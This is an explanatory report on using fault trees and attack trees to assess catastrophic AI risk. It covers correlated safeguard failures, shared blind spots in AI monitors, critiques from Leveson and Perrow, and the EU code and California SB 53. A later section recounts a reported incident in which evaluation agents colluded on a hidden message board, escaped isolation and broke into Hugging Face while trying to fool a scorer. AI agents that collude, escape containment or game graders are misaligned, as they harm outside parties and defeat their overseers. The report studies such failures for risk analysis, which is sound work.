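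Testers can give only an upper bound on the probability of serious misbehaviour they have never seen. The figure of one in 18,000 for the gravest kind of misbehaviour in OpenAI's replayed tasks is an upper bound, so an analyst should not enter it in a fault tree as the expected rate. If there are near misses and future requests will resemble past ones, Jones and colleagues' method can give a forecast that is usually within a factor of ten. Evaluation awareness makes both the bound and the forecast less reliable, because a model that can recognise tests might behave well only in them.

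The other inputs have to be estimated by judgement, because no test measures the chance that a criminal group will try, that a thief will steal the model weights, or that a new kind of misbehaviour will appear in the next release. Applying a test result to real use also takes judgement. In the earlier illustration, if an analyst thinks the true attack rate in situations like AISI's simulation could be anywhere from 3 to 90 per cent, the result ranges from 0.3 to 9 attacks per million tasks. The analyst can narrow that thirtyfold range only by finding out how Astra behaves when it believes the situation is real, and running the same simulation another thousand times would not help.

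## What happens when safeguards fail together or an attacker picks the route?

A company could correctly measure how often its refusals, filter and account monitoring each fail, and still badly underestimate how often all three fail on the same request. This can happen when one cause produces two or more of the failures, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The program shared by a reactor's four shutdown channels was an example of such a cause.

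In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen split a shared cause into a root cause, which is the original defect or event, and a coupling factor, which exposes several items to it. Coupling factors include a shared design, software, maintenance staff or location. For an AI company, the root cause might be training data with almost no examples in some rare language, and the coupling factor might be that the company trained both its model and its filter on that data. Adding the missing examples would make the two less likely to fail together and would also improve each one individually. Training the filter on different data would leave the gap in the model, but the filter might no longer share it.

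### One cause, two safeguards

In the earlier invented example, someone gets dangerous help and nobody stops them if a thief has stolen the model weights (S, probability 0.002), or if the refusal (R, 0.1), the filter (C, 0.05) and the monitoring (M, 0.2) all fail. The probability of this outcome was 0.0030. Now suppose that one request in 100 is worded in a way that gets past both the model and the filter (J, 0.01).

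The company's measured failure rates for its safeguards already include the failures that J causes. The total rates must therefore stay the same, so failures from other causes must be slightly rarer than before. The refusal works only if J is absent and nothing else defeats it. If *r* is the probability that something else defeats it, then 0.9 = 0.99 × (1 − *r*), which gives *r* = 0.0909. The same calculation gives 0.0404 for the filter and, if J can defeat the monitoring too, 0.1919 for the monitoring.

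| Cut set | J defeats refusal and filter | J defeats monitoring too |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| J, with a monitoring failure if one is needed | 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 | 0.01 |
| Three separate failures | 0.0909 × 0.0404 × 0.2 = 0.0007 | 0.0909 × 0.0404 × 0.1919 = 0.0007 |
| Total | 0.0047 | 0.0127 |

In the last column, J is a cut set of order one, and the total is more than four times the original 0.0030.

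Testing each safeguard alone would reveal none of this, because the failure rates would still be 0.1, 0.05 and 0.2. The company would have to send the same requests through all the safeguards together. Out of 1,000 requests, about one should get past all three if the failures are independent, about three if J defeats the refusal and the filter, and about 11 if J defeats everything. The company could also look only at the requests that the model failed to refuse. The filter should miss 5 per cent of those if the failures are independent, but nearly 14 per cent with J. Either test works only if the requests include the wording that causes the problem.

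J also changes which safeguard is most worth improving. In the original example, halving the failure rate of any one of the three lowered the total by 0.0005. If J defeats both the refusal and the filter, halving the monitoring's failure rate lowers the total by about 0.0014, while halving the refusal's failures from other causes lowers it by less than 0.0004.

Large improvements to the refusal and the filter may achieve little if J isn't fixed. Suppose the company cuts the failure rate of each to 0.02. If the two failed independently, the chance that both fail would drop from 0.005 to 0.0004. With J, it drops only from 0.0136 to 0.0101.

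### The beta factor

If analysts can name a shared cause, they should give it its own basic event. In Rausand and Lundteigen's example, two pressure sensors can both give false readings because solids have plugged the pipe connection they share, or because someone calibrated both wrongly. Engineers add one more event to cover shared causes that nobody has identified or has data on. They usually estimate that event's probability with the beta factor, which K. N. Fleming introduced for nuclear plants in the mid-1970s.

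The beta factor, β, is the rate of common-cause failures divided by the total failure rate of one component. If β is 5 per cent, one failure in 20 disables all the duplicates at once. For two identical sensors, either of which is enough to stop an accident, Rausand and Lundteigen give the average probability of failure on demand as approximately

[(1 − β)λτ]² / 3 + βλτ / 2

where λ is the rate at which one sensor develops hidden faults and τ is the time between tests. The first term covers two separate faults, and the second covers a shared one. The chance that a given sensor has a fault grows steadily between tests, from zero to about λτ. Its average is therefore λτ/2, and the average of its square is (λτ)²/3.

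Suppose each sensor develops a hidden fault once in 50 years and engineers test both every year, so λτ is 0.02. A single sensor would be out of action 1 per cent of the time. If faults were independent, the probability that both sensors were out of action would be 0.00013. With a β of 5 per cent, independent faults contribute 0.00012 and shared faults contribute 0.0005, so the total is nearly five times as high. A third identical sensor would almost eliminate the contribution from independent faults but leave the contribution from shared faults unchanged. With this β, adding identical sensors can therefore reduce the probability that all are out of action to no less than a twentieth of the probability for a single sensor.

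The standard IEC 61508 gives β values between 0.5 and 5 per cent for the logic units of safety systems, and between 1 and 10 per cent for sensors and for final elements such as valves. Across the range for sensors, the probability in the example rises from 0.00023 to 0.0011. An engineer finds the value for a particular system by answering 37 questions about topics such as separation, diversity and staff training. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many of the questions are ambiguous and that the scores seem somewhat arbitrary. A checklist that Humphreys proposed in 1987 grades eight factors and can give values from 0.1 to 30 per cent. It gives more weight to operating procedures than to keeping the components apart.

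In the AI example, J accounts for 10 per cent of the refusal's failures and 20 per cent of the filter's. These values are at or above the top of the standard's range, but the standard was written for hardware, so there is little reason to expect AI safeguards to fall within that range.

The beta factor also assumes that a common cause disables every duplicate. *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models*, by Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, found 20 versions of the model. The original works well for pairs but underestimates the reliability of larger groups. An analyst who applied a single β to refusal, filter and monitoring would have to use the last column of the table, with a total of 0.0127, even if J never affected the monitoring. Some later versions have separate parameters for failures that disable two components, three components and so on, but each parameter needs its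 own data.

A Bayesian network is more flexible. For each event, the analyst gives a probability for every combination of outcomes of the events it depends on. Three safeguards would need seven probabilities instead of three: one for the refusal, two for the filter (depending on whether the refusal failed) and four for the monitoring (depending on which of the other two failed). Jackson and colleagues favour this approach for attacks in which the later stages depend on the earlier ones, but warn that experts find it hard to supply well-calibrated numbers.

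### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Filters and monitors are often language models themselves, so it matters how much different models' errors overlap. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They took models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards and measured how often two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer. If the errors were unrelated, this would happen only as often as chance predicts.

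| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Almost every pair agreed more often than chance would predict. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions and compared their ratings with people's. The models' errors were again strongly correlated, although suitability for a job is partly a matter of opinion.

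Using a different company's model gives only limited protection against shared errors. After allowing for accuracy, sharing a developer raised the agreement rate by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8 on Hugging Face. Most of the agreement remained between models that shared neither. In one case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

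More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If this holds for safeguards, β could rise as individual failure rates fall, and better models would add less protection than their separate test results suggest.

More recent evidence supports this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

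Layered safeguards usually let any one monitor stop a request, rather than taking a majority vote, so the danger is that all of them miss it. In the Colombian test, all 15 models were wrong on 1.6 per cent of the questions. If each had independently been wrong half the time, all 15 would have failed together on only one question in about 33,000. An older comparison, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models got wrong. Sometimes they all gave the same wrong answer, but on other questions their answers were hardly more alike than chance would predict. A few of these shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key, which would make the models look more alike than they are.

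None of these tests measured missed safety alarms. Their results make independence a poor default assumption for two language models, but they cannot give the value of J for a particular model and filter.

### A monitor from the same family

Kim and colleagues also studied what happens when one model grades another. The judge answered each question itself and marked the other model's answer correct if the two matched, so it also marked shared mistakes correct. Judges systematically overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company or with the same architecture.

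Suppose the judge is wrong on half of the questions that the other model gets wrong. If the two pick the same wrong answer in 60 per cent of those cases, the judge accepts 30 per cent of the other model's errors. Two closely related Llama models in the Helm data agreed on 97 per cent of the questions they both got wrong. At that rate, the judge would accept nearly half of the errors.

A company that uses one of its own models to monitor another should therefore expect the monitor to miss some of what the other model misses. For example, if neither model detects that a series of harmless-looking questions adds up to a weapon recipe, the first will answer and the second will not raise an alarm. In a fault tree, that shared blind spot should be its own basic event, placed above the separate failures of the two models. The company can estimate its size by having people check a sample of cases,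 including some that the monitor passed. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating error rates against known correct answers for each pair of model and judge.

A monitor from another company may help somewhat, but a simple program that blocks network connections probably has less in common with the model. The program would not stop a dangerous answer in text, so it cannot replace the filter.

### When someone chooses the route

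J had a probability of 0.01 because one request in 100 happened to have wording that defeats both the refusal and the filter. An attacker who discovers that wording can use it every time, which leaves only the monitoring and raises the probability of the top event from 0.0047 to about 0.20. If the wording also defeats the monitoring, the probability rises to 1.

Security specialists use attack trees for this kind of problem. In *Attack Trees*, Schneier (1999) puts the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it below, joined by AND and OR as in a fault tree. A thief can open a safe by picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting the safe open, or arranging beforehand for someone to install it badly. To overhear the combination, the thief has to listen in AND get the owner to say it aloud.

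The analyst can then assign a cost to each step. The cost of an AND gate is the sum of its inputs' costs, because the attacker has to pay for every step. For an OR gate, it is the cost of the cheapest input, because the attacker needs only one. In one of Schneier's examples, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If the owner raised that person's pay until a bribe cost $80,000, the cheapest such attack would still cost only $60,000, because the thief would switch to threats.

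The same switching affects probabilities. Suppose an attacker can get dangerous help from a model in three ways. Rewording the request works 30 per cent of the time, splitting it into innocent-looking parts works 5 per cent of the time, and pretending to be a vetted researcher works 1 per cent of the time. The company then improves the model's training so that rewording works only 2 per cent of the time.

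| What the attacker does | Chance of success before | Chance of success after |
|---|---|---|
| Picks a route at random | 12% | 2.7% |
| Picks the route with the best odds | 30% | 5% |
| Tries each route once, with independent results | 34% | 7.8% |

An ordinary OR gate gives the last row. If the attacker has only one try, the gate's value is its largest input, and the rewording fix lowers that value only by the difference between the best route and the next best.

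An attacker can also weaken an AND gate by getting past the safeguards one at a time. If the model's refusal and the filter fail independently with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.05, someone trying random wordings needs 1/0.005 = 200 attempts on average to get past both at once. If the attacker can see which safeguard stopped the request, and can keep a wording that fools the model while changing the part that the filter catches, the average falls to 10 + 20 = 30, because the attempts needed for each safeguard are added, like Schneier's costs, rather than multiplied. A company could make this harder by not revealing which safeguard blocked a request. Each attempt also gives the monitoring another chance to flag the account, so monitoring is particularly useful against persistent attackers, unless they can keep opening new accounts.

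The best route depends on the attacker. Schneier points out that terrorists may be willing to die, while bored students usually won't try bribery. In the AI example, stealing the weights might cost $5 million and getting past the three safeguards $20,000 (both figures are invented). A lone criminal would not try to steal the weights, so securing them better would not affect that person. A government that wants unlimited use of the model might consider $5 million cheap. Theft accounted for two-thirds of the risk in the original calculation, but that figure combines both kinds of attacker and may not be accurate for either.

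### Can an attack have a probability?

After the September 2001 attacks, the US Department of Homeland Security promoted a formula that calculates risk by multiplying the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds, and its consequences. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that a method for assessing accidents does not work for attackers who study their options first. They imagine an attacker who knows how the defender has ranked five possible attacks by likelihood. The attacker avoids the two ranked most likely, because the defender may be ready for them, and the two ranked least likely, because they may be too hard. That makes the third-ranked attack the most likely, so the ranking becomes wrong once the attacker knows it.

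Keeping the analysis secret does not solve the problem. In another of their examples, attack A has a 30 per cent chance of success and attack B a 60 per cent chance, and a successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can reduce the deaths from one kind of attack to 100,000, or the deaths from either kind to 200,000. An analyst who expects the attacker to choose B would put all the money into defending against B. But the attacker might be able to find out in advance whether an attack will work. Their figures imply these average losses:

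| What the attacker can find out first | Deaths if the defender protects only against B | Deaths if the defender protects against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each attack will work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Protecting only against B is best if the attacker can learn nothing, and worse in the other two cases. When the defender doesn't know what the attacker knows, Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case loss, which here means protecting against both. The example also shows which value to use for an OR gate. An attacker who has to guess has a 60 per cent chance of success, the larger of the two inputs. An attacker who can learn beforehand whether each attack will work has a 72 per cent chance, the ordinary OR-gate result of 1 − 0.7 × 0.4.

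Records of past attacks can mislead for a similar reason. In Brown and Cox's invented data, attack B worked about twice as often as attack A among both skilled and unskilled attackers. Yet A succeeded 46 per cent of the time overall and B only 11 per cent, because skilled attackers had mostly used A and unskilled ones had mostly used B. If the defender blocks A and the skilled attackers move to B, the attackers' overall success rate goes up. Similarly, a filter's success rate against real users may be high for some trick only because nobody competent has tried it yet.

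Ezell and colleagues, whose 2010 defence of the formula prompted the article, see no fundamental difference between these probabilities and those for accidents, because both depend on what the analyst currently knows. They propose that intelligence analysts consider what terrorists know when estimating the chance of an attack. On this view, an expert can give a separate attack frequency for each set of defences instead of one fixed number. In the example above, an analyst who knew that the attacker could investigate B but not A would assign a probability of 0.6 to B and 0.4 to A, and would correctly choose to protect against both.

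Brown and Cox recommend modeling an attacker's decisions, but they argue, and repeat in a rejoinder, that an estimate may be "worse than useless" if the attacker knows something the analyst does not. The dispute is therefore largely about how much analysts can know, which for AI probably depends on the kind of misuse. A company can see in its logs how ordinary rule-breakers react when it changes a filter, and correct its estimates within weeks, but it has no such record for a group planning a biological attack.

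A fault tree for misuse should separate "someone attempts this route" from "the attempt succeeds". The analyst should re-estimate the probability of an attempt whenever the defences change, including defences on other branches, because blocking one route can send attackers to another. If the analyst has no good basis for an estimate, they can set this probability to 1, as the nuclear regulator in effect does for shared software faults. The result is no longer the yearly risk of a catastrophe, but it doesn't depend on guessing what an attacker will do.

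## Which catastrophes does a fault tree leave out?

An analyst can allow for shared causes and clever attackers only if the tree contains the events they affect. A tree may leave out a catastrophe because nobody thought of one of its causes, because the parts interacted badly even though each worked as specified, or because the outcome depended on order, timing or feedback.

Omitting a route to disaster makes the calculated probability too low, and the error matters most when the calculated figure is small. Suppose a tree gives a probability of one in a million, and there is a 1 per cent chance that it omits a route with a probability of one in a thousand. The possible omission adds 0.01 × 0.001, or ten in a million, so the total is eleven times the calculated figure. If the tree had given a probability of 10 per cent, the same omission would make almost no difference. Most published estimates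 for AI catastrophes are at least 5 per cent, so only a large omission would change them much. Omitted routes are a bigger problem for a company that uses a fault tree to argue that its system is safe.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has criticized fault trees for decades. In her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), she gives the example of NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which crashed in 1999. The probable cause was that the software treated brief signals from sensors on the landing legs as a sign that the spacecraft had landed, and shut down the engines too early. The legs normally produced such signals as they unfolded during the descent, and the software was designed to treat signals from those sensors as a landing, so both did what their designers expected.

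Leveson told the trade magazine Control that more and more "accidents are occurring even though nothing failed". In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), she argues that fault trees, bow-ties and standard PRA rest on assumptions that no longer cover all the causes of accidents. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list some of these assumptions: components fail, one failure leads to another, and the failures are random, so an analyst can derive a probability. The lander's software would have made the same mistake every time it received those signals, so its error was not random in this sense.

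A fault tree can still represent the accident. The early shutdown is a command fault, and an analyst who asked what could send a false landing signal might have identified the legs as a source. But the analyst would have needed to know how both the legs and the software behaved, which a list of broken parts would not have shown.

Leveson also objects that chains of events are subjective. According to Psych Safety's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, a summary of her 2004 paper, investigators choose where to stop tracing causes back, and usually choose somewhere convenient. The MIT notes describe the crash of a DC-10 airliner as a chain in which a cargo door fails, the floor collapses, the hydraulics fail and the aircraft crashes. A chain that starts at the door leaves out that another DC-10 had lost a cargo door two years earlier, and doesn't explain why DC-10s were still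 flying with doors that could fail the same way.

Her alternative treats safety as a problem of control. *Engineering a Safer World*, as quoted in *Accident analysis and systems thinking* (2016), attributes accidents to inadequate enforcement of safety constraints at every level, from design to daily operation. She built system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) on this idea. The analyst lists a system's control actions, such as an order to stop a test, and asks when it would be dangerous to give each one, withhold it, or give it too late. STPA can reveal bad interactions without starting from a broken part, but it doesn't produce a probability.

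### Perrow's normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after studying Three Mile Island, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. The parts of these systems interact in ways that operators neither expect nor immediately understand, which Perrow called interactive complexity. The systems are also tightly coupled, meaning that one event quickly leads to the next and there is little slack for recovery.

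A university is complex but loosely coupled, so people can usually take a week to sort out a confused decision. A dam is tightly coupled, but people can see fairly easily how it might fail. Perrow thought nuclear plants were both complex and tightly coupled. He also thought these properties called for opposite kinds of management, because unexpected interactions require people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires strict central control.

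In Perrow's view, adding a safeguard can create new interactions and make the system harder to understand. A fault tree would show the safeguard's benefit, but would show the harm only if the analyst had foreseen the interaction. Perrow's theory is hard to test because there is no agreed way to measure complexity or coupling, and after an accident it is easy to decide that a system had too much of both.

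Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, similarly suspect that fault trees and event trees alone are too simplistic to give deep insight into catastrophic risks from AI, because technical, economic and political factors interact. But they think variations of the two methods could be very useful, and they recommend bow-ties more strongly than STPA.

### When the order matters

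The output of an ordinary AND gate doesn't depend on the order in which its inputs occur. *Dynamic* fault trees add gates that do depend on order, such as the priority-AND gate, whose output occurs only if its inputs occur in the order listed. Ruijters and Stoelinga give the example of a system with a primary unit, a backup, and a switch that turns the backup on. The system fails if both units fail, or if the switch fails and then the primary fails. If the switch fails after turning on the backup, its failure does no harm.

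Suppose the two units and the switch each have an independent 10 per cent chance of failing within a year, with the same failure rate and no repairs. The chance that both units fail is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The chance that the switch and the primary both fail is also 0.01, but the switch fails first in only half of these cases, which gives 0.005. Subtracting the 0.0005 chance that both routes happen gives a total of 0.0145. An ordinary AND gate would also count the harmless order, in which the primary fails first, and give 0.019, about a third too high.

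The minimal cut sets become cut sequences, which here are "switch, then primary", "primary, then backup" and "backup, then primary". Oddly, making the primary fail sooner can make the priority-AND gate's output event less likely, because the primary is then more likely to fail while the switch still works. Ruijters and Stoelinga warn that such behaviour often indicates a mistake in the model or a poor design.

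Tracking the order of failures takes a lot of computation. Analysts often convert a dynamic tree into a Markov chain, a model with one state for each possible history of failures. Three components, each working or broken, have 8 possible combinations but 16 possible histories. Ten components have 1,024 combinations and almost 10 million histories. Programs can shrink the chain by analysing parts of the tree separately and merging states whose differences don't affect the result.

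### Change that feeds on itself

Even a dynamic tree treats each basic event as something that either has or hasn't happened. A company that slowly relaxes its safety rules may never reach a moment that anyone would call a failure. An analyst can choose a threshold, such as "fewer than half of the alarms get a human review", but the risk starts rising before the company crosses it.

Feedback is harder still to represent, because an event in a fault tree cannot cause itself, even indirectly. The analyst has to cut the feedback loop somewhere or draw a separate copy of the event for each time round. Marais and Leveson's *Archetypes for Organisational Safety* instead uses system dynamics, which models how quantities influence one another over time, to describe common ways an organisation's safety culture goes wrong.

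Training an AI model can create a feedback loop. If cheating earns a reward, training makes the model more likely to cheat, which earns it more rewards. Suppose a model cheats on one task in 1,000 and each round of training multiplies that rate by 1.5. After ten rounds, it cheats on 5.8 per cent of tasks. With a multiplier of 1.3, it cheats on only 1.4 per cent. A fault tree cannot represent this growth rate, but an analyst could use a separate model of training to estimate the cheating rate at a given date and enter that figure in the tree.

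### Can the gaps be filled?

A fault tree can include a catch-all event for causes it doesn't name, like the ones in ASI-PATH, but the probability of that event is hard to choose. If one past incident in four had a cause that was missing from the tree, the analyst could divide the calculated total by 0.75, so a total of 0.003 would become 0.004. To make this correction, the analyst needs a record of similar incidents and has to assume that missing causes will account for about the same share of future ones, and engineers still can't learn from it what to fix.

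Another reply is to define the top event by its outcome. "An AI system causes mass deaths" includes routes that nobody has imagined, whereas "an AI system escapes and builds a weapon" is limited to one route. A broad outcome can't make the list of causes complete, but it can lead analysts to consider safeguards that work whatever the cause, such as cutting off a system's network access.

The most practical way to handle omissions is for analysts to revise the tree as they learn. Koessler and Schuett want companies to assess risks continuously, especially before releasing a model. Revision works well for accidents that people survive and study. For a catastrophe that people might not survive, analysts would have to learn from smaller incidents, and the company would have to recognize those incidents as warnings.

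### The Hugging Face intrusion

An incident in July 2026 provides a test of these criticisms and replies. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well two of its models could hack. It switched off the usual filters against hacking and ran tens of thousands of agents, which were meant to be isolated from one another and from the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

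OpenAI invited METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found an unsanctioned message board that one of them had set up on a shared internal service. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

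Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the permitted way. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board.

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking for answers to the test, and OpenAI's technical report gives a similar explanation, but METR concluded that their main motive was to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the answers without solving the tasks. They assumed the scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them, and hoped data at Hugging Face would help them get around this check. No such check existed, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

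METR's account seems more convincing, because agents that already had the answers had little reason to steal them. Which account is right also affects what OpenAI should change. OpenAI could keep answers out of reach if the agents were mainly trying to get them, but if they were mainly trying to fool a scorer, it might help more to give them credit for reporting that a task is impossible.

### A tree drawn afterwards

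The tree below is a reconstruction from the reports by OpenAI and METR. Neither organisation drew it.

- Agents under evaluation break into another company's systems, which requires ALL of
  - evaluation design: the test includes tasks that agents cannot complete as intended, AND
  - model behaviour: agents break the rules instead of giving up, AND
  - isolation: agents share what they find, AND
  - containment: agents reach the internet, AND
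  - monitoring: nobody stops the agents before they break in, AND
  - outside defences: the other company's security fails

The monitoring event has to specify when the agents are stopped. "Monitoring fails" would be too vague, because OpenAI's monitoring worked well enough to raise an alarm on 19 July, six days after the attack ended. That alarm led to the discovery that OpenAI's agents were responsible. A priority-AND gate could express the same requirement by specifying that the failure to stop the agents comes before the break-in.

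OpenAI calls the incident "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", but it was practically certain that some agents would get an impossible task, because there were tens of thousands of agents and a fifth of the tasks were apparently impossible. A single cut set of order six would still seem to support OpenAI's description, since the probability would be one in a million if each of the six events had an independent one in ten chance.

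The events were not independent either. OpenAI's review found that cheating, probing of the surrounding systems and serious unauthorized communication had all increased during training runs that contributed to the research model, and that training had sometimes rewarded such behaviour. Suppose that rule-breaking, communication and escape always occur together, with a chance of one in ten, and that monitoring and outside defences each still fail one time in ten. The probability is then one in a thousand, which is a thousand times higher than the first answer.

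The AND gate may also be wrong, because the fact that all six events happened does not prove that all six were necessary. In the UK AI Security Institute's test the same month, a single agent was responsible for most of the unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. A less ambitious intrusion at Hugging Face might not have needed a message board.

### What could an analyst have known?

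An analyst could have listed most of these kinds of failure before OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July. The details and the scale are another matter:

| Event | Available beforehand | Known only afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation design | Large tests often contain broken tasks | How strongly the unsolved tasks drew agents to the board |
| Model behaviour | METR had reported in May that agents often broke constraints on hard tasks | How much such behaviour had grown during training |
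| Isolation | Researchers had discussed collusion between AI systems, and OpenAI staff had seen agents leaving messages | Hundreds of agents would organise a joint attack |
| Containment | Barrett and Baum's 2016 tree included escape through an overlooked channel | The particular route |
| Monitoring | Operators sometimes misjudge alarms, as nuclear analysts knew | Better monitoring would probably have caught the agents over a day before the break-in |
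| Outside defences | Companies get hacked | Agents could go from a first foothold to wide control in under 13 hours |

The scale would have been the hardest part to foresee. If each of 1,200 agents had acted alone, with a one in 1,000 chance of attacking, an analyst would have expected about one attacker. But after one agent on the board showed that a way in worked, participation among agents there rose from about 20 per cent to more than 90 per cent. Each discovery made joining more useful for other agents, and as more joined, they made further discoveries. Some ruined their own chances of passing so that the others could learn from the result. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators described the incident as "absolutely wild", although METR had already documented rule-breaking on hard tasks.

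OpenAI had better information than an outside analyst. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm, and the staff on duty traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, the agents' activity overloaded the shared service, and responders found that someone had taken control of it. They closed the known weaknesses and restarted the tests, but the next day agents reached the internet again through a different weakness.

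The responders had in effect updated the containment branch but not the isolation branch. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of the response did not yet understand why the agents' communication mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several missed warnings. Regularly revising the fault tree could therefore have worked here, but only if someone had collected the observations in one place and had the authority to stop the tests.

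The June alarm reached people who decided to let the run continue, so a better monitor would not have been enough either. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The tree should therefore have an OR gate under the monitoring event, with one input for no alarm reaching the staff in time and another for the staff receiving an alarm but not stopping the agents.

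The reconstruction has serious limits as evidence. OpenAI chose the dates that METR could investigate and could redact confidential information, though METR reports that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. METR had far too much material to read by hand, so it relied heavily on AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack.

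METR did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or how well the safeguards worked, so those parts of the fault tree depend on OpenAI's account of its own failures. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that an investigation covering the behaviour's origins in training could take weeks or months.

One intrusion also isn't enough to estimate a failure rate for any of the six events. Even a well-measured rate would not apply to ordinary use, since OpenAI's later experiments suggest that the standard instructions and software it uses with deployed models can make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise systems during ExploitGym.

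## What use do current AI risk proposals make of fault trees?

Most current proposals for assessing catastrophic AI risks borrow parts of fault tree analysis, such as working backward from the harm or asking which failures must occur together, but do not rely on a fault tree alone. Regulators in Europe and California ask AI companies to assess catastrophic risks but do not specify which kind of risk model to use.

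### What the rules ask for

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies with the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice, describes one way to fulfil them. Companies that sign the code commit to writing scenarios for each serious risk, modelling the risk with "at least state-of-the-art" methods, and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. Jackson and colleagues point out that the code does not define the state of the art and that experts have not agreed on what it is. The code is much more detailed about testing models, listing suitable qualifications for testers and suggesting at least 20 business days for most tests.

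A company can follow the code without giving any probabilities, because it may express its estimate as a score such as "moderate" or "critical". It also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, mainly in terms of what the model can do. The criteria must include a safety margin for uncertainty, such as the possibility that somebody gets around the safeguards, but the company decides how large the margin should be.

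The code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the date the Commission would start enforcing them.

California comes closer to stating a top event. The State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a law on the most advanced models, defines a catastrophic risk by the size of the harm and by what the model does. Written as gates, the definition looks like this:

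- A single incident is catastrophic, which requires BOTH
  - enough harm: the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people, OR more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property
  - one of three kinds of conduct: the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, OR it carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight, OR it evades the control of its developer or user

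Jackson and colleagues summarize the first condition as more than 50 deaths, which is too narrow because an incident that seriously injured 51 people and killed nobody would also qualify. The number was a political choice. An earlier version of the bill set the line at more than 100 people, according to an analysis for a committee of the California State Assembly.

An analyst would still have to add some details before using this definition as a top event. SB 53 covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that the developer's model will materially contribute to such an incident, but it doesn't set a maximum probability or the period over which to calculate that probability. The definition also excludes some outcomes that a general tree for AI harm would include. If criminals used a model for 1,000 separate frauds costing $2 million each, the total damage would be $2 billion, but no single incident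 would meet the definition.

The European code describes loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, without requiring a minimum amount of harm. A model's escape could therefore be the top event in a tree for the European code, but only one of the events leading to the top event in a tree for SB 53.

The two sets of rules also differ in how much analysts could learn from them about near misses, the incidents that stop short of harm and that gave nuclear analysts their most useful evidence. Under the European code, companies are to consider near misses when they identify risks. SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, but three of the four kinds involve actual harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A theft of model weights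 would not count if it had not yet led to anyone being hurt.

### What each proposal borrows

In their 2023 review of methods for AI companies, Koessler and Schuett did not select fault trees, objecting that they reduce the causes of a catastrophe to linear chains of events that either happen or do not. But they recommended the fishbone method, which they consider a special type of fault tree. A team writes the feared event at the head of a drawing shaped like a fish skeleton, gives each category of causes its own bone, and keeps asking why. If the event is an AI agent avoiding shutdown during a test, the categories could include the model's abilities, the researchers' biases and the test procedure, including moments when no one is watching, such as a change of shift.

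A fishbone diagram has no gates, so it can record that nobody was watching and that the model could copy itself, but not whether the escape required both. It is useful for collecting candidate events for a fault tree, but not for working out how many failures it would take to cause a catastrophe.

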